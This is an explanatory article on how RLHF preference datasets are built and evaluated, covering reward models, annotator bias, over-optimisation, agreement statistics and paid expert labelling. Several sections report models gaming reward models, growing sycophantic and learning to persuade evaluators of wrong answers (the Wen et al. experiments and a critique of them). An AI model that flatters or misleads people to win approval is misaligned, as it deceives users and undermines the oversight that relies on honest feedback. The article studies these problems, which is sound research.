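# Why human-feedback datasets for AI alignment are hard to evaluate, and what expert review adds

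## How preference datasets were made and used

A preference dataset contains prompts, each with two or more answers and a label showing which answer an annotator preferred. An annotator is anyone who labels data, with or without training in the subject of the prompt. Between about 2019 and 2024, AI developers relied largely on these datasets to align language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Aligning a model means bringing what it writes closer to what users and developers want. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the labels to predict which answers people would prefer and trains the model to produce such answers.

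Preference data is needed because language models are first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. The resulting model is fluent, but continuing a web page is a different task from following an instruction. Further training on good examples written by people helps only up to a point. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) noted in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that imitation training doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. Asking a person which of two texts is better captures that difference directly, provided the person notices it.

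### One comparison, from label to model

Stiennon and colleagues, then at OpenAI, worked on summaries of Reddit posts. In one of their examples, a 20-year-old man is nervous about his first ever date and wants tips. He will cycle to the beach the next day with a girl he met at a festival. The post is the prompt, and the task is to summarise it in fewer than 48 tokens.

Two of the summaries that the researchers print describe the same post, and each has a fault. The poster's own summary says that he is going on a first date after three years in a relationship and is terrified, and it asks what to bring and do. It overstates his fear, since the post says only that he is "a bit scared". The other summary, by a model trained only to imitate human summaries, describes a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks the same questions, but it omits that this is his first date. If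 an annotator weighs the two faults and picks the model's version, the next stage receives the post, the two summaries and her choice, but not her reasons.

The next stage is the reward model, a model trained on the preference dataset to give each answer a score. It usually rests on a formula that goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

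probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives the poster's summary a score of 1.5 and the other summary 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, which means the model predicts that annotators will choose the poster's summary about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Because the formula uses only the difference, scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give about 0.73. The scores therefore have no natural zero, so Stiennon and colleagues set the average score for human-written summaries to 0.

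Training compares these predictions with the annotators' choices. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the annotator's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator agreed with the prediction and 1.31 if she disagreed, as ours did. Training then adjusts the scores to reduce the penalties across the whole dataset. A label that contradicts the current scores changes them more than one that confirms them, whether the annotator misread the post or noticed something the scores did not reflect.

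In the last stage the summarising model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring text more likely. No person needs to read anything here. Left alone, the model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well, so Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a charge for moving away from the starting model:

reward = score − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

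If the new model is ten times as likely as the old one to write a certain summary, that summary's score is reduced by 2.3β, where the constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty preserves some variety in the output and keeps it close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

For the beach date, the finished model wrote that the poster is going on his first ever date tomorrow, is cycling to the beach, would like tips, and is a bit nervous and excited. This summary is more complete than either earlier attempt, but it is also the longest of the three, and its closing "Thanks!" adds no information. Overall, people preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned by imitation alone. When the researchers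 controlled for length, the preference for their feedback-trained models over the human summaries dropped by about 5%, though the larger of those models still won about 65% of the time.

### Who did the labelling

The summarisation dataset holds 64,832 comparisons. OpenAI's researchers had too little time to make them all themselves, so they hired annotators through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and through the labelling companies Scale and Lionbridge. The annotators were to apply the researchers' definition of a good summary, which was one that conveys the post faithfully to someone who can read only the summary. An earlier project had produced summaries that annotators rated highly but researchers thought fairly poor, so this time the team gave the annotators detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and kept checking their choices against those of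 the researchers.

Two years later OpenAI applied the method to many kinds of instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the result, InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the language model GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after screening them for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful text. Over 96% of the dataset was in English. Most prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website, and the contractors wrote others. Annotators therefore usually judged answers to a stranger's request and had to guess what the stranger wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that these guesses could be wrong.

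The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt instead of choosing between two. A ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. This is an efficient way to collect data, but it makes a dataset look larger than it is, because all the pairs in a ranking come from one person's reading of one prompt. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as if they were separate judgements, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it fitted its training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. They therefore kept all the pairs from each prompt together in training. The reward model's dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

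The standard also changed within the project. Annotators put helpfulness to the user first for the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same contractor could rightly choose one answer in training and the other in the evaluation. Annotators preferred the answers of the InstructGPT version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mainly their annotators and themselves, and did not claim to have captured human values at large.

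Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF) came out in the same year and took a much looser approach. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) largely let their annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, rather than defining the words for them. The annotators were crowdworkers from Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The researchers hoped that a large and varied collection would serve as well as a smaller, more heavily checked one.

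Crowdworkers held conversations with a model, and at each turn they typed a message, picked one of two replies and continued from there. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for help with any task they liked and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* reply, so anyone using this data to train a harmless model has to reverse the labels. Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred a reply. Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. Over three rounds of collection with successively better models, they gathered about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

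Anthropic selected its workers by how well they wrote and did not filter them by the quality of their labels. The researchers looked at the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They conjectured that people who write well also judge well. When the researchers later compared the workers' choices with their own, the two agreed only about 63% of the time. The researchers also did not expect workers to do much fact-checking. They told workers that lying isn't helpful, but found that workers still often preferred replies with web links that did not work.

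Many datasets followed, including OASST1 (2023), a crowd-sourced collection in which people rated the quality of answers. In AI-labelled datasets, a language model replaces the human annotator. Developers also mix the two kinds. For example, the training data in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) draws on OASST1, HH-RLHF and model-generated preferences.

### From crowdworkers to paid professionals

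Researchers still use HH-RLHF, though it was made with models that are now far out of date. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) uses it as the default training set for a new RLHF method and then tests the resulting models on other preference data. But researchers often reuse only the prompts. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) takes the answers to imitate from GPT-5.1, a much later OpenAI model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, takes its RLHF prompts from HH-RLHF and all its scores from a ready-made reward model, without using the original labels in training.

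*Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* (2026) reports a test on 500 HH-RLHF prompts in which a language model, instead of a person, judges which answer is better. The AI judge compares each pair of answers in both orders, and a model wins only if its answer is chosen both times. The judge uses short written definitions of helpfulness and harmlessness, with harmlessness as a strict requirement. Anthropic's crowdworkers had no such definitions. A good result "on HH-RLHF" in 2026 may therefore not depend on any of the crowdworkers' choices, and may reflect a standard they never applied.

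Preference reward models now have alternatives. The reward can instead come from a program that checks the answer, which suits mathematics and code, or from an AI judge that scores the answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) keeps the preference model for open-ended tasks, where no program can verify a response. *RRC* (2026) trains reward models on HelpSteer3 (2025), a newer preference dataset with 40,500 labelled examples.

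Developers of commercial models have turned to experts, meaning annotators or reviewers with professional training and practice in the subject, whether or not they judge accurately. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, by CNN's Gold, describes a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford and now works through Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers. She asks a model questions from real cases, sometimes as a worried parent would ask them and sometimes in the jargon of an intake form. Mercor's experts then grade the answers against a rubric they wrote with others in their field, and the grades are used in training. Mercor says it hires software engineers most, ahead of experts in finance, medicine and law. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, describes more adversarial work, in which experts write clinical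 cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make the model fail, and then correct its answer.

The market is large, though most figures for it come from people with a stake in it. Gold cites an estimate of at least $17 billion from an analyst at PitchBook, a firm that tracks private companies. In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Its chief executive claims a gross revenue of $3 billion a year at the current rate, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026). Much of that money probably goes to the experts. Dagens PS, using Mercor's website, estimates that the company pays them over $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year.

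Developers who pay several times the ordinary rate for expert judgement are betting that it is worth the difference. Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for attorneys and up to $120 for software engineers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor reports an average of $111, compared with $31 for AI trainers in general and $12 to $25 for simple tasks.

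To test that bet, or to evaluate any preference dataset, one has to ask what the labels measure, how consistent they are, and whether better labels would produce a better model. Annotators of the Reddit summaries applied a standard written by OpenAI's researchers, while the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF mostly applied their own. High pay does not guarantee consistent labels. Mercor once hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon* to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier, and found that people disagree about what is funny. In the work on *Rufus-Air*, training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts noticeably damaged the model's other abilities, especially coding. The training ignored the labels entirely, so more careful labelling could not have prevented the damage.

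## What a preference label stands for

A proxy is something measurable that people use in place of a target that is impossible or impractical to measure. It works as long as ranking items by the proxy gives roughly the same order as ranking them by the target, which depends on the items. Page count may be a fair proxy for effort among ordinary student essays, but it becomes a poor one once students learn that the marker counts pages.

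A preference label is a proxy for the quality of an answer, and RLHF builds further proxies on it. The answer's quality shapes the annotator's impression, which leads to a label. The labels then determine the reward model's scores, and those scores steer the trained model's behaviour. Each step can lose or distort information, as the summaries of the beach-date post illustrate.

| Step | What can go wrong | How it could happen with the beach-date summaries |
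|---|---|---|
| Quality to impression | The annotator misses an error, or tone and length sway her | She overlooks that one summary omits the "first date" |
| Impression to label | The label leaves out her reasons, and she may have no settled preference | She finds both summaries poor, but the label shows a win for one |
| Label to score | The reward model picks up features that merely accompany the chosen answers | Any summary that ends with a request for tips gets a higher score |
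| Score to behaviour | Training finds answers that score well for the wrong reasons | Summaries grow longer because length raises the score |

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reduces this chain to three rewards. The oracle reward is what the developer truly wants, such as a correct program. The human reward is the rating people give, usually in a hurry. The training reward is an automatic score that approximates those ratings. Researchers can measure the gaps between the three when a task has an answer key, but most prompts in a preference dataset don't have one.

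Without an answer key, evaluators can still check whether annotators agree. Agreement shows reliability, which is how far independent judgements of the same item coincide. But reliable judgements can lack validity, which is how far they measure what they are meant to measure. In the programming task that Wen and colleagues used, different people's verdicts on the same programs correlated at 0.63, but their verdicts correlated with actual correctness at only 0.49. If people had made their mistakes independently, their verdicts would have correlated with each other at only about 0.24 (0.49 squared). Much of their agreement therefore came from something other than correctness. They usually tested a program with two or three simple inputs, so they probably missed the same hard cases.

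*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators who work under the same conditions may be biased in the same direction. Quality checks based on agreement don't remove this shared bias.

### What sways annotators

The HH-RLHF crowdworkers who chose replies with dead web links were responding to the look of a source. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested such effects by giving language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, assertively, in simple words or in complex ones. They also collected ordinary answers for comparison. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, looked for factual errors in 1,500 answers. The researchers carefully checked 300 answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

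| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, but the researchers found the most errors there. The researchers compared styles using only about 60 answers in each, and they conceded that their own annotations weren't strictly unbiased. The gap between the two groups on ordinary answers is too large for these limitations to explain. The effect of tone also appeared when a separate group of workers rated how assertive each answer sounded, regardless of the instruction that had produced it. Complex language had no such effect on the workers' factual judgements.

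A confident tone may therefore hide errors from the annotators whose labels are meant to penalise them. Assertiveness also correlated with perceived overall quality at 0.68. This correlation alone doesn't show that annotators were fooled, because good answers may sound more assertive.

Hosking and colleagues also found that a flaw on one criterion lowers an answer's ratings on others. They sometimes showed workers an answer to a different prompt. Such an answer should fail on relevance, but that doesn't make it less factual. Workers nevertheless marked it down for factual errors and for contradicting itself. Asking annotators to judge each criterion separately therefore doesn't guarantee that they can do so.

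Biases toward length and flattery have been documented for longer. In the same study, ratings rose with length until answers became repetitive. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier findings that longer answers are over-represented among chosen answers in preference datasets, and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight skew toward length. It also cites evidence that agreement with the user's beliefs is one of the best predictors of which answer people prefer. AI researchers call such agreement sycophancy when it comes at the expense of accuracy.

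Later work has moved some of the blame from the annotators to the reward models. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models and three AI judges.

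The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The exaggerated features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model. People picked the flattering version about half the time, while the AI judges picked it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of this to the training data. When only one answer in a pair was a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the rate was 54.4%. A reward model can use even a modest preference like this to predict the labels, and may then apply it where no annotator would. When the researchers added counterexamples to the training data, the rate of conflict fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%. However, their pairs exaggerated each feature, so the human results are weak evidence about subtler flattery, and newer models have since replaced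 the AI judges they tested.

The biases persist in 2026, though not always in the same direction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that an older reward model rewarded wordiness, while some state-of-the-art ones overcorrect and penalise it. *Reward Bias Substitution* adds that reward models rely on several correlated features, so correcting for one, such as length, can redirect training towards others, such as flattery.

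### Choosing the best of many answers by a flawed score

Errors in a score matter more when a developer uses the score to choose among answers. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an error, and that quality and error vary independently, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The developer generates 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n sampling.

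Variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected score is therefore 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5. To find its expected quality, one can use a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which in this case reduces to

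expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

When quality and error have equal variances, quality makes up half of the winner's score on average, so the winner's expected quality is about 1.25. If the developer could see quality directly, the best of 16 answers would have an expected quality of 1.77. To match that with the flawed score, the developer would need to generate about 100 answers. The winner is still much better than average, but its score overstates its quality because answers whose errors raise their scores are more likely to win.

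Whether a second annotator helps depends on how her errors relate to the first annotator's. If their errors are independent, averaging their scores halves the variance of the error and raises the expected quality of the winner from 1.25 to 1.44. If they make exactly the same errors, averaging changes nothing. The pair with independent errors therefore produces the better result despite its lower reliability: their scores correlate at only 0.5, while the pair with identical errors agrees perfectly.

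So far the errors have been random with respect to what the answer is like. A systematic lean is worse, because training amplifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse training on the standard RLHF reward, with its β-weighted charge for drifting from the starting model. The ideal result of such training gives each answer a probability proportional to

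probability under the starting model × exp(score / β)

Suppose a user states a false belief in a prompt, and the starting model endorses it 30% of the time. Annotators prefer the endorsing answer to an honest correction in 60% of comparisons. The formula that turns labels into scores gives the endorsing answer an advantage of about 0.4. If the answers are otherwise alike, training with β = 1 raises endorsement from 30% to 39%. With β = 0.2, which lets the model move much further from its starting behavior, the same labels raise endorsement to 76%, a stronger lean than the annotators' 60%.

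The bias could also have gone the other way. Shapira and colleagues show that with light training, sycophancy grows if answers that endorse false beliefs score higher on average than answers that correct them, and shrinks if they score lower. How often the starting model endorses the false belief also matters. If it did so 1% of the time, training with β = 0.2 would raise that to about 7%. In their computational experiments, score gaps in favour of agreement were common. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025, though the feedback behind it included signals from users as well as paid annotators.

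### When more training makes answers worse

In the best-of-16 example, a higher score always means higher expected quality, though not as high as the score suggests. Purely random errors like these therefore can't explain why a model trained too long against a reward model sometimes gets worse. Gao and colleagues measured this decline, which they call over-optimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

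Measuring it with people would have taken too many labels, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They defined true quality as this "gold" model's score. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against the smaller models' scores and tracked the gold model's scores for those answers.

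The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Two formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the answers have moved from those of the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm used in the RLHF penalty. The constants α and β come from fitting the curves (this β is unrelated to the strength of the penalty). Roughly, α is the initial rate of improvement and β is the rate at which over-optimisation reduces it.

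With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The gold score has risen by 1.25 at that point, and the entire gain is gone at d = 5. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, returning to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, compared with twice for best-of-n. Gao and colleagues devised the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000.

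They attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike any the reward model had seen in training. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep raising its scores as answers get longer, so selecting for high scores produces answers that are longer than is useful. The penalty for moving away from the starting model is supposed to prevent this, but in these experiments it worked no better than stopping the training early. The researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

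More labels do help. In the same experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and beyond that more data gave better gold scores. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how quickly the benefit grows, both in theory and with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of labels. The achievable gain is roughly proportional to

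√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. If K is large enough not to matter, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the gain by only about 41%. The law fits their experiments closely and also holds when the labels are noisy.

Newer methods that skip the reward model and train directly on the labels have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

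All these experiments treat a model's judgement as the truth. They measure what goes wrong after labelling, when a reward model learns from the labels and another model exploits its mistakes. They can't detect a gap between the labels and what people want, a limitation Gao and colleagues acknowledge. If annotators share a preference for confident errors, training on a million more of their labels would make the reward model reproduce that preference more precisely.

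### Wrong answers that people approve

Wen and colleagues tried to measure that gap by having people judge answers to tasks that had an answer key. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it on their own test cases and earned more for correct verdicts. Each evaluator judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

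The researchers trained one version of the story model with a reward model made for this task and another with a reward model based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. They then calculated how often evaluators approved wrong answers.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
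| Story questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, evaluators' overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. Evaluators spent at least as much time on these answers as on those from before RLHF, so lower effort does not explain the result. Some of the later answers supported a wrong choice with invented statistics, which one evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. One incorrect program from after RLHF passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. A clearer program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

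Aaryan Chandna and Lukas Fluri, advised by Micah Carroll, raise a serious objection to these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They reviewed the code, repeated part of the experiment, and report that the training had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models didn't see the story. A model trained under these conditions can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones. In the programming task, the training also cut off about a third of the prompts.

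When Chandna and Fluri used full stories, a newer base model and a few other changes, training against the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the signs of exploiting the reward model disappeared. When they truncated the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy fell to near chance, though the reward still didn't rise at the expense of accuracy. The truncation therefore explains why the model learned so little, but it may not explain all of the original result. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

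The objection undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it does less to weaken the experiment's findings about people. The evaluators had access to the whole story and still approved 41% to 47% of wrong answers before RLHF, a result that doesn't depend on the later training. The rise in approval of wrong answers after RLHF still shows that persuasive wrong answers exist and that evaluators with three minutes will accept many of them. Whether training leads a model to produce such answers depends on whether answering correctly is an easier way to get a high score.

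### The case for preferences

Advocates of preference data can argue that it covers most of what users want. Hosking and colleagues asked one group of workers to mark ten types of error in 900 answers and another group to give each answer an overall rating. Six of the ten types lowered the ratings, and the other four were too rare in the sample to have had much effect. Some supposed biases may also be legitimate tastes. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) concedes that people often favour detailed answers, which are naturally longer, and sometimes ask for them.

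The defence works well for length. An annotator who wants more detail isn't making a mistake when she picks the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* therefore requires only that a reward model never rank a wrong answer above a right one just because the wrong one is wordier. It uses mathematical questions, where an answer can be expanded without becoming less correct.

Preference labels are a less reliable measure of factual accuracy. In the ratings that Hosking and colleagues collected, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's rating the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the user's own material lowered it far less. A rating can thus reflect nearly every kind of error and still give too little weight to those that take the most effort to check. That balance may be right for a user who wants a pleasant product description, but it is wrong for one who asks about a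 drug dose. A dataset that pools both kinds of prompt gives the reward model little basis for treating them differently.

A better measure than preference labels often exists for open-ended answers but takes more work, though advocates also argue that there is none. The answer key for the story questions also came from people, with three to five readers per question and no time limit. The evaluators who approved nearly half of the wrong answers differed from these readers mainly in having three minutes and working alone. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on the key, it answered correctly more often and its wrong answers misled people far less often. For jokes or letters of condolence, however, more reading time wouldn't produce a key, because careful readers may still want different things.

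## What an agreement figure tells you

Developers of preference datasets usually report how often their annotators agree. The simplest measure is percent agreement: take every case in which two people labelled the same item, and count the share in which their labels match. The early RLHF projects at Anthropic and OpenAI reported these figures:

| Annotators | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers with crowdworkers | HH-RLHF replies | about 63% |
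| InstructGPT's training annotators with one another | Answers to varied instructions | 72.6% |
| Annotators who produced no InstructGPT training data, with one another | Answers to varied instructions | 77.3% |
| OpenAI's researchers with one another | Summaries | 73% |

Bai and colleagues called the 63% poor. Ouyang and colleagues reported the other three figures, including one for summaries from OpenAI's earlier project. They called their own figures "quite high" for such a complex task.

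These figures are hard to compare. The 63% measures agreement between crowdworkers and researchers, while the others measure agreement between people doing the same job. It is also based on only about 320 comparisons, so sampling error alone could move it by about five points either way. Bai and colleagues suspected that they had drawn a poor sample, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set. But they had already dropped the pairs on which workers expressed only the weakest preference, so agreement on all the pairs workers judged was probably lower.

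OpenAI screened the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data but not a second group, whose members agreed with each other more often. The second group may have had easier pairs to compare, or its members may have relied on the same simple cues, so their higher agreement doesn't show that they judged better.

### Removing what chance would produce

Two people who flip coins will agree on half of all two-way choices. Cohen's kappa removes that share:

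kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. The order of the two answers in a preference pair is arbitrary, so each position should win about half the time and chance agreement is 50%. Raw agreement of 73% then gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.46, which is nearly half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Raw agreement of 63% gives 0.26, or about a quarter.

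Chance agreement is higher when one label is much more common than the other. If two annotators each call 95% of answers safe, but pick those answers at random, they will agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Agreement of 91% on such labels would give a kappa of only about 0.05.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, explains when to use each statistic. Cohen's kappa suits two people who both label every item with unordered categories. A variant called Fleiss' kappa suits larger panels, and the members may change as long as every item gets the same number of labels. Crowdsourced data often has gaps and varying numbers of labels per item. Krippendorff's alpha can handle both:

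alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha can also count a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one, which matters for ratings on a scale. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between annotators + remaining variance)

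The same scores can show no agreement on one statistic and high agreement on another. Suppose one annotator scores three answers 2, 4 and 6 on a seven-point scale, and another scores them 3, 5 and 7. They never give the same score, so percent agreement and Cohen's kappa are both 0. But they rank the answers identically and are always one point apart. The average squared difference between their scores for the same answer is 1, while the average across all pairs of the six scores is 7, so alpha for numerical scales is 1 − 1/7, or 0.86. The ICC is 0.89, and it is below 1 only because the second annotator scores every answer one point higher.

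None of these statistics has a natural cut-off. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, a kappa of 0.26 is "fair" and one of 0.46 is "moderate", but Caban points out that the scale was meant for behavioural science and has no special authority in AI evaluation. Krippendorff asked for an alpha of 0.80 for reliable conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. The highest of the four early figures, 77.3%, converts to about 0.55, well below both. These thresholds are meant for drawing conclusions from the labels themselves, but training can tolerate noisier labels because random errors partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons.

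### From agreement to accuracy

With some assumptions, agreement can also show how accurate the labels are. Suppose that one answer in each pair is truly better, that two annotators each pick it with probability a, and that they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives

a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

For an agreement of 63%, a, the probability that an annotator picks the better answer, is about 0.75, so roughly a quarter of the labels are wrong. A reward model that always picks the better answer would therefore match only about 75% of these labels. The InstructGPT training annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, so the same model would match about 84% of their labels.

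The agreement figure measures how well a second annotator predicts the labels, and it is lower than the ceiling because she also makes mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on the labels of four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of annotators in those four groups 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6%. They therefore did about as well as another annotator, but apparently fell well short of the 84% ceiling.

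That gap may not be real, because the calculation also assumes that every pair is equally difficult. Suppose that 26% of pairs are so obvious that every annotator gets them right, and that annotators guess on the rest. They will agree on all the obvious pairs and half of the others, which again gives 63% agreement. They will also be right only 63% of the time, so a perfect reward model would match only 63% of their labels. Real datasets fall between these extremes. As long as annotators do at least as well as guessing on every pair, the ceiling is between 63% and 75% for the Anthropic figure and between 73% and 84% for InstructGPT, so OpenAI's reward models may already have been close to their limit.

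The two annotators may also differ in accuracy, and Anthropic's researchers probably did better than its crowdworkers. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, 63% agreement would mean the crowdworkers were right only about 66% of the time. A reward model tested on the crowdworkers' labels could then score at most about 66%.

Shared mistakes, like those of the students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues, distort the calculation more. If two annotators are each right 75% of the time but always make the same mistakes, they agree on every pair, and the formula gives an accuracy of 100%.

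A reward model can also learn mistakes that annotators share, and then it may predict the labels better than a perfect model would. This may have happened with BeaverTails, a safety dataset from Peking University. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed on which answer was more helpful 62.39% of the time. That implies a ceiling of at most 75%, but a reward model matched 78.13% of the helpfulness labels in its test set. However, the agreement figure comes from a later and larger release than the one used for the reward model, so the earlier labels may instead have been more consistent.

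All of this assumes that one answer is better. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, instead treat a careful label as a random draw from the preferences of a whole population and a careless one as a coin flip. Under this model, 63% agreement could arise in two ways. Everyone may prefer the same answer, but annotators flip a coin on about half of the labels, so a quarter of the labels are wrong. Or every annotator may be careful, and the population is split about three to one on each pair. No labels are wrong in that case, and "accuracy" only means matching the majority's preference.

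More careful work would raise agreement when annotators disagree out of carelessness, but not when their tastes differ, so a developer needs to know why they disagree before trying to fix it. Liu and colleagues argue that checking annotators against an expert works poorly when tastes legitimately differ. They propose testing whether each annotator's own judgments are consistent.

### Agreement that a developer can enforce

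A developer can raise agreement by telling annotators what to choose and rejecting work that doesn't comply. Ji and colleagues describe this process in unusual detail. To label answers to provocative questions, they used 70 crowdworkers whom a contractor, AIJet, selected from about 200 candidates. Candidates qualified by matching the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a test. The researchers then checked at least 10% of each batch and accepted the batch only if agreement reached 90%.

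The researchers rejected every batch for the first two weeks. Workers had to decide whether an answer was safe and rank the competing answers in a single step, and they disagreed with the researchers about what "harmless" meant, including whether a false answer could be harmless and how an assistant should discuss gun control. The researchers then split the task in two. Workers first checked each answer for 14 kinds of harm, such as privacy violations and animal abuse, and then ranked the answers. This raised agreement by about 15%. Over two months, agreement in the batch checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

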